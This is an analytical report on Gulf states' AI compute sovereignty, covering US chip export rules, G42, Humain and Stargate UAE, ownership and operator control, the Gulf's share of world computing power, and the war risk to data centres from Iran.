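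The US government has the most power over export permission, because one decision by BIS can stop every American supplier at once. *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (Kachwala, 2025) relayed a report that G42 was looking to AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm for some of the campus's computing capacity. G42 is already Cerebras's biggest customer, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). All three companies are American, so a US export ban would stop them too. Meinhardt and colleagues report a milder case, in which US controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

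Huawei is the obvious alternative outside the United States, but the Gulf's leading AI companies have largely given it up. When G42 announced that it would drop Chinese hardware, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said, "We cannot work with both sides" (Confino, 2023). Humain has promised never to buy from Huawei.

Domestic chipmaking is a long way off. Mubadala backs GlobalFoundries, a large American chipmaker, but GlobalFoundries' factories do not make processors as advanced as Nvidia's. Meinhardt and colleagues also mention Mastiska, which offers chips developed in the UAE, but consider the path from designing chips to real independence long and uncertain.

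The buying country's control may depend more on who operates a data centre than on where it is. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system and to make, check and carry out decisions about it. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle would normally do these things. G42 could cut the power or lock the doors, but threatening to do so would be of little use outside a serious dispute.

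G42 has offered to let American partners observe even the machines it runs itself. According to the UAE Embassy, it is testing a system that would show them US-made chips in the UAE in real time and track every workload on those chips. An Emirati ministry renting the chips would want to know whether the Americans could see only who was using them or also what they were being used for.

Both local and American law apply when the operator is American. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. An American court could therefore order Oracle to hand over an Emirati customer's files. Microsoft and AWS have promised European customers that they will contest any order to suspend services and will pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of European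 privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an admission that storing data locally does not remove the legal risk.

Customers can reduce that risk by keeping the encryption keys themselves. This protects stored files well, but a machine normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. A stronger protection is to have a local company run the cloud on American technology. In France, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which does this with Google's technology. The strongest option is to disconnect the machines from the American provider's network, as some defence agencies do.

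Electricity is where the Gulf states have the most control, because no American agency can switch it off. Nuclear power, one of the planned sources for the Abu Dhabi campus, is a partial exception. Under a 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE gave up enriching uranium in return for cooperation on civilian nuclear energy. The embassy cites the agreement as evidence that the country can be trusted with sensitive technology. It is also a precedent for the UAE accepting a binding limit to get American technology.

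### What G42 would give up by becoming American

G42's owners may have to give up control of the company to secure its chips. Its licence-free access ends in April 2027 unless it has become a US company by then or obtained a new approval. The Next Web argued that export control was now about who owns the company holding the chips, rather than which chips go where.

If G42 sold a majority of its shares to American investors and BIS accepted this as enough, G42 would have a much more dependable supply of chips. But the new owners could decide which customers to serve first, whether to expand in Abu Dhabi or Texas, and whether an Arabic model with little commercial value was worth the money. American courts would also have a much clearer claim on data that G42 holds in the UAE, including any records it keeps for the Emirati government.

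The UAE could try to protect itself in the terms of the sale. It could keep a special share with a veto over certain decisions, as governments sometimes do when they privatise important companies. It could also move G42's government work into a separate company before the sale. But the more control it kept, the less reason Washington would have to treat G42 as American.

The July 2026 rule offers another option, because the Federal Register notice sets no expiry date for Emirati government agencies' licence exemption. A ministry could therefore own a national cluster while G42 became an American business with customers abroad. The exemption excludes state-owned corporations and grantees, but BIS did not explain whether this exclusion applies to the Technology Innovation Institute, the state-funded maker of Falcon. If it does, the institute might have to use a ministry's machines instead of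 buying its own.

Just Security takes nearly the opposite view of who gained control in July. It argues that the United States gave away "control over compute", one of its most valuable assets, because G42 can now buy millions of chips, build huge data centres at home and abroad, and host the most advanced models.

This argument holds for chips that have already arrived, which American officials would find very hard to recover. It is less convincing about future supply, because G42 needs new chips regularly to stay competitive and Washington can stop those shipments at any time. Just Security itself says that a change of leadership in Washington could put the decision at risk.

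### A national cluster and a leased one

The difference between owning a cluster and leasing it out would be clearest if relations between the US and the UAE broke down. Suppose BIS stopped all chip exports to the UAE and ordered American companies to withdraw. A cluster that Emirati engineers owned and ran could keep running Falcon for ministries for several years. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI would presumably remove its models. G42 would keep the buildings, and perhaps the chips, but lose its main customers.

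The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud gives the emirate partial control. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the cloud as operational, with more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs for government departments and regulated industries. An Abu Dhabi government department sponsors the cloud, and Oracle operates it on infrastructure from G42. Sensitive government data is supposed to stay in the emirate. If Oracle left, the data and probably the chips would stay, but Abu Dhabi would need new staff and might have to replace much of the cloud software.

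At 2 kW per chip, this cluster needs about 8 MW, or 4 per cent of the power of the campus's first phase. A government can evidently do a good deal of its own work on a small part of what G42 is building. (CNAS gives a budget of $3.54 billion, or nearly $900,000 per GPU, so the figure must cover much more than the cluster.)

Leasing capacity to an important US company brings in rent and gives the company a reason to want good relations with Abu Dhabi, but the tenant can withdraw. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in the United Kingdom on its own initiative, badly damaging the British government's plans for sovereign AI. The UAE is more exposed in one respect. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* expected American customers to use and resell the computing power from G42's site.

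### What researchers have counted

Several groups have tried to measure compute sovereignty, a country's control over the computing power behind AI. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, divide it into three questions: how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They examined nine cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market.

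The researchers found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips, and those 132 were in only 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suitable for training models, while the other nine had only chips for running them. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by a domestic cloud provider. Most of the AI chips came from Nvidia.

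The census covered nine providers but not Core42 or Humain, so the Gulf states could not have done well on ownership. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may matter in their home markets. The census's three questions are still a good way to assess the Gulf's position. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have AI data centres on their territory and own some of them, but depend on American companies for the chips.

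Richardson and colleagues looked at operators instead of owners. They searched public sources until the third quarter of 2024 and found 775 existing or planned data-centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries. Few projects disclosed their computing power, so the researchers used reported investment as a substitute. US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 per cent.

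The American share could be anywhere from 48 to 84 per cent, because the operators of another 36 per cent of the investment are unidentified. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because a government that had attracted Microsoft or Google would usually advertise it. The search also ended before the Gulf agreements of May 2025.

CNAS counts only projects with government backing and public money. By June 2026 it had found 185, and Nvidia supplied GPUs for 45 per cent of those that involved infrastructure. That is probably an underestimate, because many projects' chips are undisclosed. About half of the national infrastructure and model projects had a known American partner. The UAE and Japan together accounted for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, though CNAS's investment figures combine announced plans with money governments have already spent.

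### Falcon, Jais and Allam

The Gulf's best claim to sovereignty is in language models. The research firm Counterpoint ranked the UAE's Falcon H1 first in its index of sovereign models for the first half of 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. Two other Emirati models, Jais 2 and K2 Think V2, and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM also ranked near the top, ahead of models from India, South Korea and France.

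Counterpoint scored government-led ownership, whether a country had built the underlying model, the model's depth in the local language and how widely people used it. None of these criteria measures how capable a model is or whose chips it needs.

National models are generally well behind the best. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found that this was true of every one trained from scratch. About two-thirds of these had fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion, more than 40 times as many.

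A smaller model can still be the right choice for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, Switzerland's national model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's models. A Gulf ministry with Arabic records that it cannot send abroad could benefit in the same way.

Some of the Gulf's national models are based on foreign ones. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a CNAS index co-author writing as consensusdrift, lists Allam among the models built on Meta's Llama. G42 had promised to remove Chinese hardware, but K2-Think, which it released with an Abu Dhabi university in September 2025, was based on Qwen 2.5 from China's Alibaba.

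The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Alibaba cannot recall a model that G42 has downloaded or read what people type into it on an Emirati machine. Gulf developers depend on Meta and Alibaba mainly for the next version. Meta's AI chief has said that the company's newer Muse Spark is not suitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has hinted that it will also become less open. If good open models become scarce, Gulf developers will have to train more of their own from scratch. That takes far more computing power, so they would need more US chips to avoid relying on foreign models.

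The engineers who train these models also gain skills that they would keep if chip shipments stopped. The UAE may find it harder than Saudi Arabia to retain these engineers, because most of its AI specialists were educated abroad and could leave.

### What Gulf officials say they want

Emirati officials rarely describe independence from the United States as their goal. In remarks on the embassy's website, Ambassador Al Otaiba said of his country's choice of American technology, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." When Washington approved G42's chips in November 2025, Peng Xiao said the infrastructure would "serve the needs of both nations", AAP reported.

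Their stated aims are mostly commercial and practical. In October 2026 Xiao presented AI services as a possible export business and said the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes noted that this was an estimate of potential reach and that G42 had named no overseas customers. At home, the UAE government wants AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors, services and operations by 2028. According to Just Security, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize using AI over training new models even before the Iran war.

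*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Emirati officials accepted the security reasons for export controls but were frustrated by how the United States applied them and classified their country. The July 2026 rule dealt with the classification. Talal Al Kaissi of Core42 has stressed the need for a "verified and viable trusted control regime", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*.

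Officials who need American chips have good reason to sound loyal in Washington, but Gulf investments suggest a little more caution. MGX has increased its investment in a Paris data centre linked to Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in the French quantum-computing company Pasqal. Just Security interprets both investments as signs of interest in keeping options outside American and Chinese technology. CSIS also found that the UAE was trying to maintain broader economic ties with China. The Gulf states seem to be hedging, though much less in the chips they buy than in other investments.

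### Whether ownership is better than renting

Critics say that sovereign AI replaces dependence on foreign cloud companies with dependence on one foreign chipmaker and one foreign government. Tech Policy Press calls what Nvidia and the cloud companies sell "sovereignty as a service". Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed five American companies' offers and concluded that the companies promise countries ownership of their AI but deepen their reliance on American technology, and that the best alternative suppliers are American too.

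*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares AI sovereignty with the fight for sovereign oil. The Gulf buyers are in a weaker position with AI than they were with oil. Saudi Arabia had bought out Aramco's American owners by 1980, and the oil was under Saudi soil whoever owned the company. If the kingdom took over an American-run data centre today, it would get chips that lose most of their value within a few years, and BIS could stop it from buying more.

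Defenders of sovereign AI, such as the Tony Blair Institute, reply that no country can claim to be self-sufficient in AI. Even the United States depends on Taiwan to make its best chips. CNAS, which is fairly critical of the sovereignty label, concludes that most countries can only choose which dependencies to accept.

Owning chips is therefore most fairly compared with renting from an American cloud company, which the Gulf states would otherwise probably do for much of their work. The US government has power over the supplier in both cases, but a cloud company can cut off a customer in a day, whereas a customer with its own chips can keep working for years while it looks for an alternative. Meinhardt and colleagues also find benefits in keeping government records in the country and giving local developers their first access to GPUs, among others.

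This is a good argument for a modest national cluster that local staff can run, but a weak one for leasing a gigawatt of data center capacity to American companies. Such a lease brings the Gulf state money and influence but hardly any control over AI.

The influence could still be valuable. The UAE can withhold land, electricity and investment, and American companies with billions of dollars of chips in Abu Dhabi would have a strong reason to lobby against a quarrel. Just Security expects the July rule to increase Emirati influence over US AI policy. But a break would hurt the UAE more, because American companies could move their work to another country, at some cost, while the UAE would struggle to find chips of the same quality elsewhere.

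## Where the computing power ends up

In December 2026 the Gulf almost certainly has less than 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If by the early 2030s the UAE and Saudi Arabia have built everything they have announced, their share will probably still be below 6 per cent. American companies are due to use most of the capacity with an identified customer.

### The Gulf projects beside American and Chinese sites

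The table compares the main figures for the Gulf with those for large sites elsewhere. The figures for GB300 orders are based on an assumed 2 kW per GPU, with each GPU counted as 2.5 H100s. The figures for Stargate UAE and the sites outside the Gulf are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Site or order | Power | H100 equivalents | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first cluster, 18,000 GB300s | 36 MW | 45,000 | Announced; amount running not public |
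| 35,000 GB300s, the approval for each Gulf company | 70 MW | 88,000 | Licensed |
| Humain's October plan, 27,000 GPUs | 84 MW | Not public | Mostly due in mid-2027 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | Running |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | 253,000 | Buildings finished, tests beginning |
| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Running |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | Running |
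| Stargate UAE in full | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 | Projected for January 2028 |
| Reported UAE import limit, 500,000 chips a year | 1,000 MW a year | 1,250,000 a year | Never officially published |
| The whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 MW | About 6 million | Planned |

Humain's October plan works out at 3.1 kW per GPU, above the 2 kW rule, mainly because most of its chips are Vera Rubins, which need more power than Blackwells. Cooling may account for some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws 20 to 50 per cent more power than its computing equipment. In a separate estimate of the power used by the world's AI chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own consumption by 2.5, which would give 3.5 kW for a GB300.

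The Times of Israel reported in May 2025 that the first phase of Stargate UAE would probably hold 100,000 chips, which fits the rule. Khazna describes its 200 MW as computing capacity, which makes 100,000 more likely than a lower count. If the 200 MW also had to cover cooling, the two buildings might hold only 60,000 to 80,000 chips.

Once full, the first phase would have about a sixth of the computing power of Colossus 2, owned by xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. In the spring of 2025, the first phase would have been the largest AI data centre in the world. According to Epoch AI, the largest at that time had 200,000 H100 equivalents, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By January 2028, when the full gigawatt might open in Abu Dhabi, Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100 equivalents, nearly twice as many as the Abu Dhabi site.

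The first phase wouldn't be the largest outside the United States either. The DayOne Nusajaya site in Johor, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100 equivalents by April 2026, and Epoch AI projected 490,000 by October.

Access to Nvidia chips gives the Gulf an advantage over Chinese sites that use Huawei's, which do less work per watt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei gets the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 170 MW. Stargate UAE's first phase would get three times as much computing power from only slightly more electricity. Comparing the two sites by megawatts alone would hide the difference in computing power.

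### The Gulf's share of the world total

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Global capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the total is now roughly 50 million H100 equivalents.

Very little of this computing power is running in the Gulf, as far as outsiders can tell. Microsoft's 21,000 or so Nvidia GPUs in the UAE and the 4,000 Blackwells in Abu Dhabi's government cloud come to about 31,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.06 per cent of the world total. That is a minimum, because it leaves out Humain's machines, whose number is not public. A generous maximum is about 460,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.9 per cent, which assumes that G42 and Humain have installed every chip approved for them in November 2025 and that American operators have another 100,000 GB300s there.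 G42 has been free to import more chips since July 2026, but it would have needed data centre space to install them.

The Gulf's plans need a different comparison, because the rest of the world will also keep building.

| Case | Gulf | World | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be running, December 2026 | 31,000 H100 equivalents | About 50 million | 0.06% |
| Generous maximum, December 2026 | 460,000 | About 50 million | 0.9% |
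| Stargate UAE in full, January 2028 | 2 million | About 135 million, if growth continues | 1.5% |
| Everything announced, about 2031 | 8 to 11 GW | More than 190 GW | Less than 4 to 6% |

The last row adds the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus to Humain's plans. Humain's stated target for 2030 is 3 GW, but Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper, reported in September that Humain was planning more than 6 GW in the kingdom. The world figure is derived from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. *Compute Forecast* projects 21 GW for Europe by 2031 and assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have about 11 per cent of the world total, more than Europe. Europe's 21 GW would then be less than 11 per cent of the total, which puts the total above 190 GW. The forecast rests on several guesses. A slowdown elsewhere would raise the Gulf's share, but it would probably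 delay the Gulf's own projects too. Most of the Abu Dhabi campus is still at an early stage. When Maccioni reported on the first gigawatt for Reuters, discussions about the other four were continuing.

Comparing announced Gulf capacity with capacity already running in other countries produces absurd results. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the UAE second, with 6.4 GW and 23.1 million H100 equivalents, nearly 60 times its figure for China. The UAE figure is more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The ranking evidently counts the Abu Dhabi campus as if it were already full of chips.

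Customs records show that 72 per cent of all AI computing power installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Gulf states share the remaining 18 per cent with Europe, Japan, Malaysia and the rest of the world.

### Who owns, runs and uses it

These shares are based on location, but a data centre can be in one country, belong to a company from another and serve customers in a third. Stargate UAE's chips will be in Abu Dhabi, while OpenAI and Oracle are to run the cluster. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names OpenAI as the user and G42 as the "likely" owner of the chips. The cluster would therefore count as Emirati by owner and American by user, while Microsoft's GPUs in the UAE would count as American by either measure.

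Worldwide, the ownership of AI computing power is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. A gigawatt of capacity owned by G42 would be an exception, even if an American company rented it.

The Emirati company G42 also uses computing power in the United States. Epoch AI lists G42 and Anthropic as users of Lake Mariner, a US site that belongs to the cloud company Fluidstack. Epoch AI projected that the site would have 270,000 H100 equivalents by the end of October 2026, slightly more than the first phase of Stargate UAE. Epoch AI does not give G42's share, which could be small. Still, G42 may well be running more chips in the United States today than on its own campus.

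The best-defined projects give a rough estimate of the American share of Gulf capacity. They total about 320 MW: 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, 36 MW in Humain's first cluster and 84 MW in its October plan. OpenAI is the expected user in Abu Dhabi. Humain launched its first cluster with xAI, and an unnamed US customer is to take 50 MW of the October plan (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). If these American companies use everything set aside for them, they will have 286 MW, or nearly 90 per cent of the total. If G42 keeps a fifth of the Abu Dhabi capacity, matching the split of chip imports that SemiAnalysis described, the American share falls to 77 per cent.

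Three-quarters to nine-tenths therefore seems a fair range for these projects, but the share could fall as the Gulf builds more. Humain and AMD plan up to 250 MW with no named American tenant, and counting all of it would bring the share down to between 43 and 50 per cent. Khazna's 100 MW site in Ajman, which Nagraj reports is nearly ready, could lower it further, depending on the tenant.

An American tenant may also serve local customers. UAE Preferred, a promotional site, describes Stargate UAE as dedicated to US companies. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the world's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times. Both descriptions can be right if OpenAI rents the machines and Emirati ministries pay OpenAI to use its models. In that case the UAE gets a fast local service, and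 OpenAI decides what the machines do.

### Training models or answering questions

OpenAI has not announced which work it will do in Abu Dhabi, but the site's size suggests it will run models for users there. A developer generally wants its largest training runs on its largest connected cluster. OpenAI already has about four times as much computing power in Abilene as the first phase in Abu Dhabi will offer, and it shares a Microsoft site in Atlanta that is three times as large as that phase. It would have little reason to train its best model in Abu Dhabi.

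The Gulf sites could still train very capable models, so a Gulf government that gained control of the machines could do a great deal with them. OpenAI's entire computing capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The first phase in Abu Dhabi has as much power as all of OpenAI had at the end of 2023, when GPT-4 was its leading model, and its chips do far more per megawatt.

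Saudi Arabia has a firmer plan for training, because Humain expected its first cluster to help train future versions of Grok. But the cluster's 18,000 GB300s have about as much computing power as 45,000 H100s, or 3 per cent of that of Colossus 2, the Tennessee cluster SpaceXAI already uses. The Saudi machines could run experiments or train smaller models, leaving the largest training runs in Tennessee.

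The full gigawatt would be better suited to frontier training. In January 2028, it would have about as much computing power as Google's planned Goodnight site would have a few months earlier. This assumes that all ten buildings stand close together, which the wartime redesign may rule out.

### Cheap power, quick power and American reach

Supporters of the Gulf sites see them as an extension of the American AI industry. They argue that the United States has the best chips and models but struggles to build power lines and power stations fast enough, while the Gulf has land, energy and rulers who can approve a project in weeks. In their view, the sites give American companies more capacity and lead customers across Asia and Africa to depend on American systems. Soliman (2026) argues in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that strict standards agreed now would keep the world's computing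 on American infrastructure and under American security rules, because emerging markets would choose US technology over Chinese.

The price of electricity is the weakest part of this case. Running a gigawatt of equipment for a year takes at most about 8.8 billion kWh, so a discount of 2 cents per kWh would save at most about $175 million a year. That is less than half a per cent of Stargate UAE's capital cost, which Epoch AI estimates at $37.9 billion. Lokshin (2026) reached a similar conclusion for the World Bank in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, using a trade model of 85 countries. In the model, computing costs differed by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices. Small problems with regulation, finance or trust cancelled the benefit of cheap power.

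The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data centre over $500 million during its life, more than 5 per cent of its value. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least double the US price for power if that lets it open a year earlier. The United States and the UAE came top of Carnegie's ranking of countries.

The UAE's construction record so far is good but not exceptional. Epoch AI dates land clearing in Abu Dhabi to June 2025, so Khazna took about 18 months to finish two 100 MW buildings. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) had reported an earlier planned finish, which Khazna missed by at least two months in a year when Iran was firing missiles at the country. Khazna's similar building in Ajman is more than a year late. Colossus 2 went from nothing to 280,000 H100 equivalents in under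 eight months of 2025, though the comparison is loose because builders start from different points.

Power may also become harder to find as the campus grows. At full size, it could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The first 200 MW would take about 1 per cent. A country can often supply that much from its existing grid, but supplying a quarter requires new power stations, which take years to build in Abu Dhabi, as elsewhere.

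### The case against moving it abroad

Critics accept that the Gulf can build quickly, but object to putting such an important asset there. In *UAE chip deal*, Combs quotes Ben Buchanan, who served in the Biden administration, as saying that "we should be careful where we send this", because computing power is fundamental to AI and America and its allies have such a lead in it. A host government can tax a data centre, hold up its permits or cut off its electricity, and it can threaten to do so during an unrelated dispute. American officials would then have to consider Abu Dhabi's reaction before opposing it over a war or oil prices.

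*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie study (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy 2026), argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. But the UAE, an absolute monarchy, is near the top of the study's economic ranking. Companies that choose locations on economic grounds will therefore build some of their capacity in a country that the study's political argument gives them reason to avoid.

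The strength of the objection depends on how much computing power moves. With less than 1 per cent of the world total, the Gulf states could inconvenience the American AI industry but not threaten it. Losing 200 MW would hurt OpenAI, but it would still have Abilene. Five gigawatts could threaten the industry, especially if one company ran a large part of its service there. Until capacity reaches that scale, the more realistic concern is that one company would depend on a single landlord.

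The terms of each deal also matter. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares four Emirati and Saudi transactions and finds that they differ significantly in how much operational control Americans have, how clear the governance is and how much authority the host has. If Amazon owns and runs its machines in Riyadh, it can switch them off and try to take them back to the US, whereas if G42 owns the chips in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI's only option is to leave.

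The American grid cannot take every data centre project, so one reply to the critics is that fewer might be built without the Gulf. But chips are scarce too, so Gulf sites add to the American industry's total capacity only where their chips would otherwise have waited for power.

### What the UAE has financed in America

The promise to match Emirati data centres with American ones was meant to settle this argument. If each megawatt built in Abu Dhabi brings another in the United States, the Gulf cannot take capacity away from America, and its money helps pay for American growth. KSL reported that G42 and MGX had already invested in OpenAI and xAI by May 2025, but those investments are stakes in companies, while the agreement concerns data centres.

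So far little is due. No capacity on the campus is confirmed as running, and when the first phase opens the UAE will owe 200 MW. Several American projects might count towards it:

- **Stargate.** The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites, The Straits Times reports, and MGX is a partner in the programme. Abilene's 824 MW is more than four times what the first phase requires. But Emirati money would have to cover about 24 per cent of Abilene's cost to pay for 200 MW of it, and the amount that MGX has put into the site is not public.
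- **Aligned Data Centers.** In October 2025 a group including MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy this American operator for about $40 billion. It had more than 5 GW running or planned. Buying an existing company adds no capacity unless the new owners then build more.
- **Lake Mariner.** G42's use of the site presumably brings its owner rent, which helps to support the loans behind it. The White House's wording, "invest in, build, or finance", does not obviously include renting.

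The other Stargate sites will take longer to add computing power. Epoch AI lists none at the sites in Michigan, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin as of their latest inspections, between late 2025 and spring 2026. The Shackelford County site in Texas, where the developer plans 1.4 GW, was due to start in January 2027.

If the promise is read loosely, the UAE has therefore met it several times over before opening a single hall in Abu Dhabi. But if only the UAE's own share of new construction counts, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it has, because neither has published a list of projects, megawatts and Emirati contributions. Officials presumably have such a list, since Lutnick held back licences in 2025 until he saw concrete plans, and they could easily publish it.

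Full delivery would answer only part of the objection. Abilene had no trouble attracting lenders, and American AI companies can raise money from many sources, so Emirati funds may replace other investors' money without leading to any additional construction. Powers (2026), in *Nvidia in the Gulf*, points out that Gulf sovereign funds have supplied Silicon Valley with capital since the global financial crisis. They got little technology or industrial improvement at home in return. The 2025 agreement changes what the Emiratis receive more than what the Americans receive, because Gulf money was already flowing to the US, while data centres in Abu Dhabi are new.

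### Data centres within range of Iran

Neither side of the offshoring argument gave much attention to missiles until the war with Iran. The known damage is to three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, which Iran hit in March 2026. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's status page still listed its services in the region as disrupted six months later. The cost of repairs and the number of machines lost are not public. Iran threatened the Stargate UAE buildings in April, but there are no reports of a strike on them.

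The length of the disruption is a warning for the whole industry. Cloud companies divide a region between several buildings so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others, but this works much less well against an enemy that can hit several in the same month. Customers with copies of their data in Europe could carry on from there, but a ministry that had to keep its records inside the country for sovereignty reasons may have had nowhere to move them.

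Builders have changed their designs more than their schedules. Besides air defences and underground halls, the Emirati redesign is likely to include extra backup power and cooling, which would keep a site running if the equipment outside were hit. State-backed companies in the UAE took steps to protect their construction workers at the height of the war and then kept building, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. Humain said it was on schedule. It was also trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, whose response will be a better test of confidence than the companies' statements.

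Data Center Map, an industry directory, now hides the addresses of sites in parts of the Middle East from the public, according to its entry *Stargate UAE*. The precaution is sensible, but Iran had already captioned its own map of the Stargate site "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", and construction on that scale would be hard to conceal from satellites.

Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had long sold themselves as safe places to invest. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the global growth of AI computing, but could slow data centres and disrupt the flow of Gulf money into AI. The loss of Gulf money might do more harm in America than slower data centres, because the matching promise relies so much on Emirati funds.

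Insurers' terms for the Gulf sites are not public. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so an owner needs special cover, a government guarantee or enough money to bear the loss. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Stargate UAE's first phase at $7.6 billion, most of it for two neighbouring buildings and their contents. If G42 owns the chips, a successful strike would destroy Emirati property, while OpenAI would lose a service it could partly move to Texas. So American tenants have a good reason to leave ownership with G42, even though owning the chips would give them more control.
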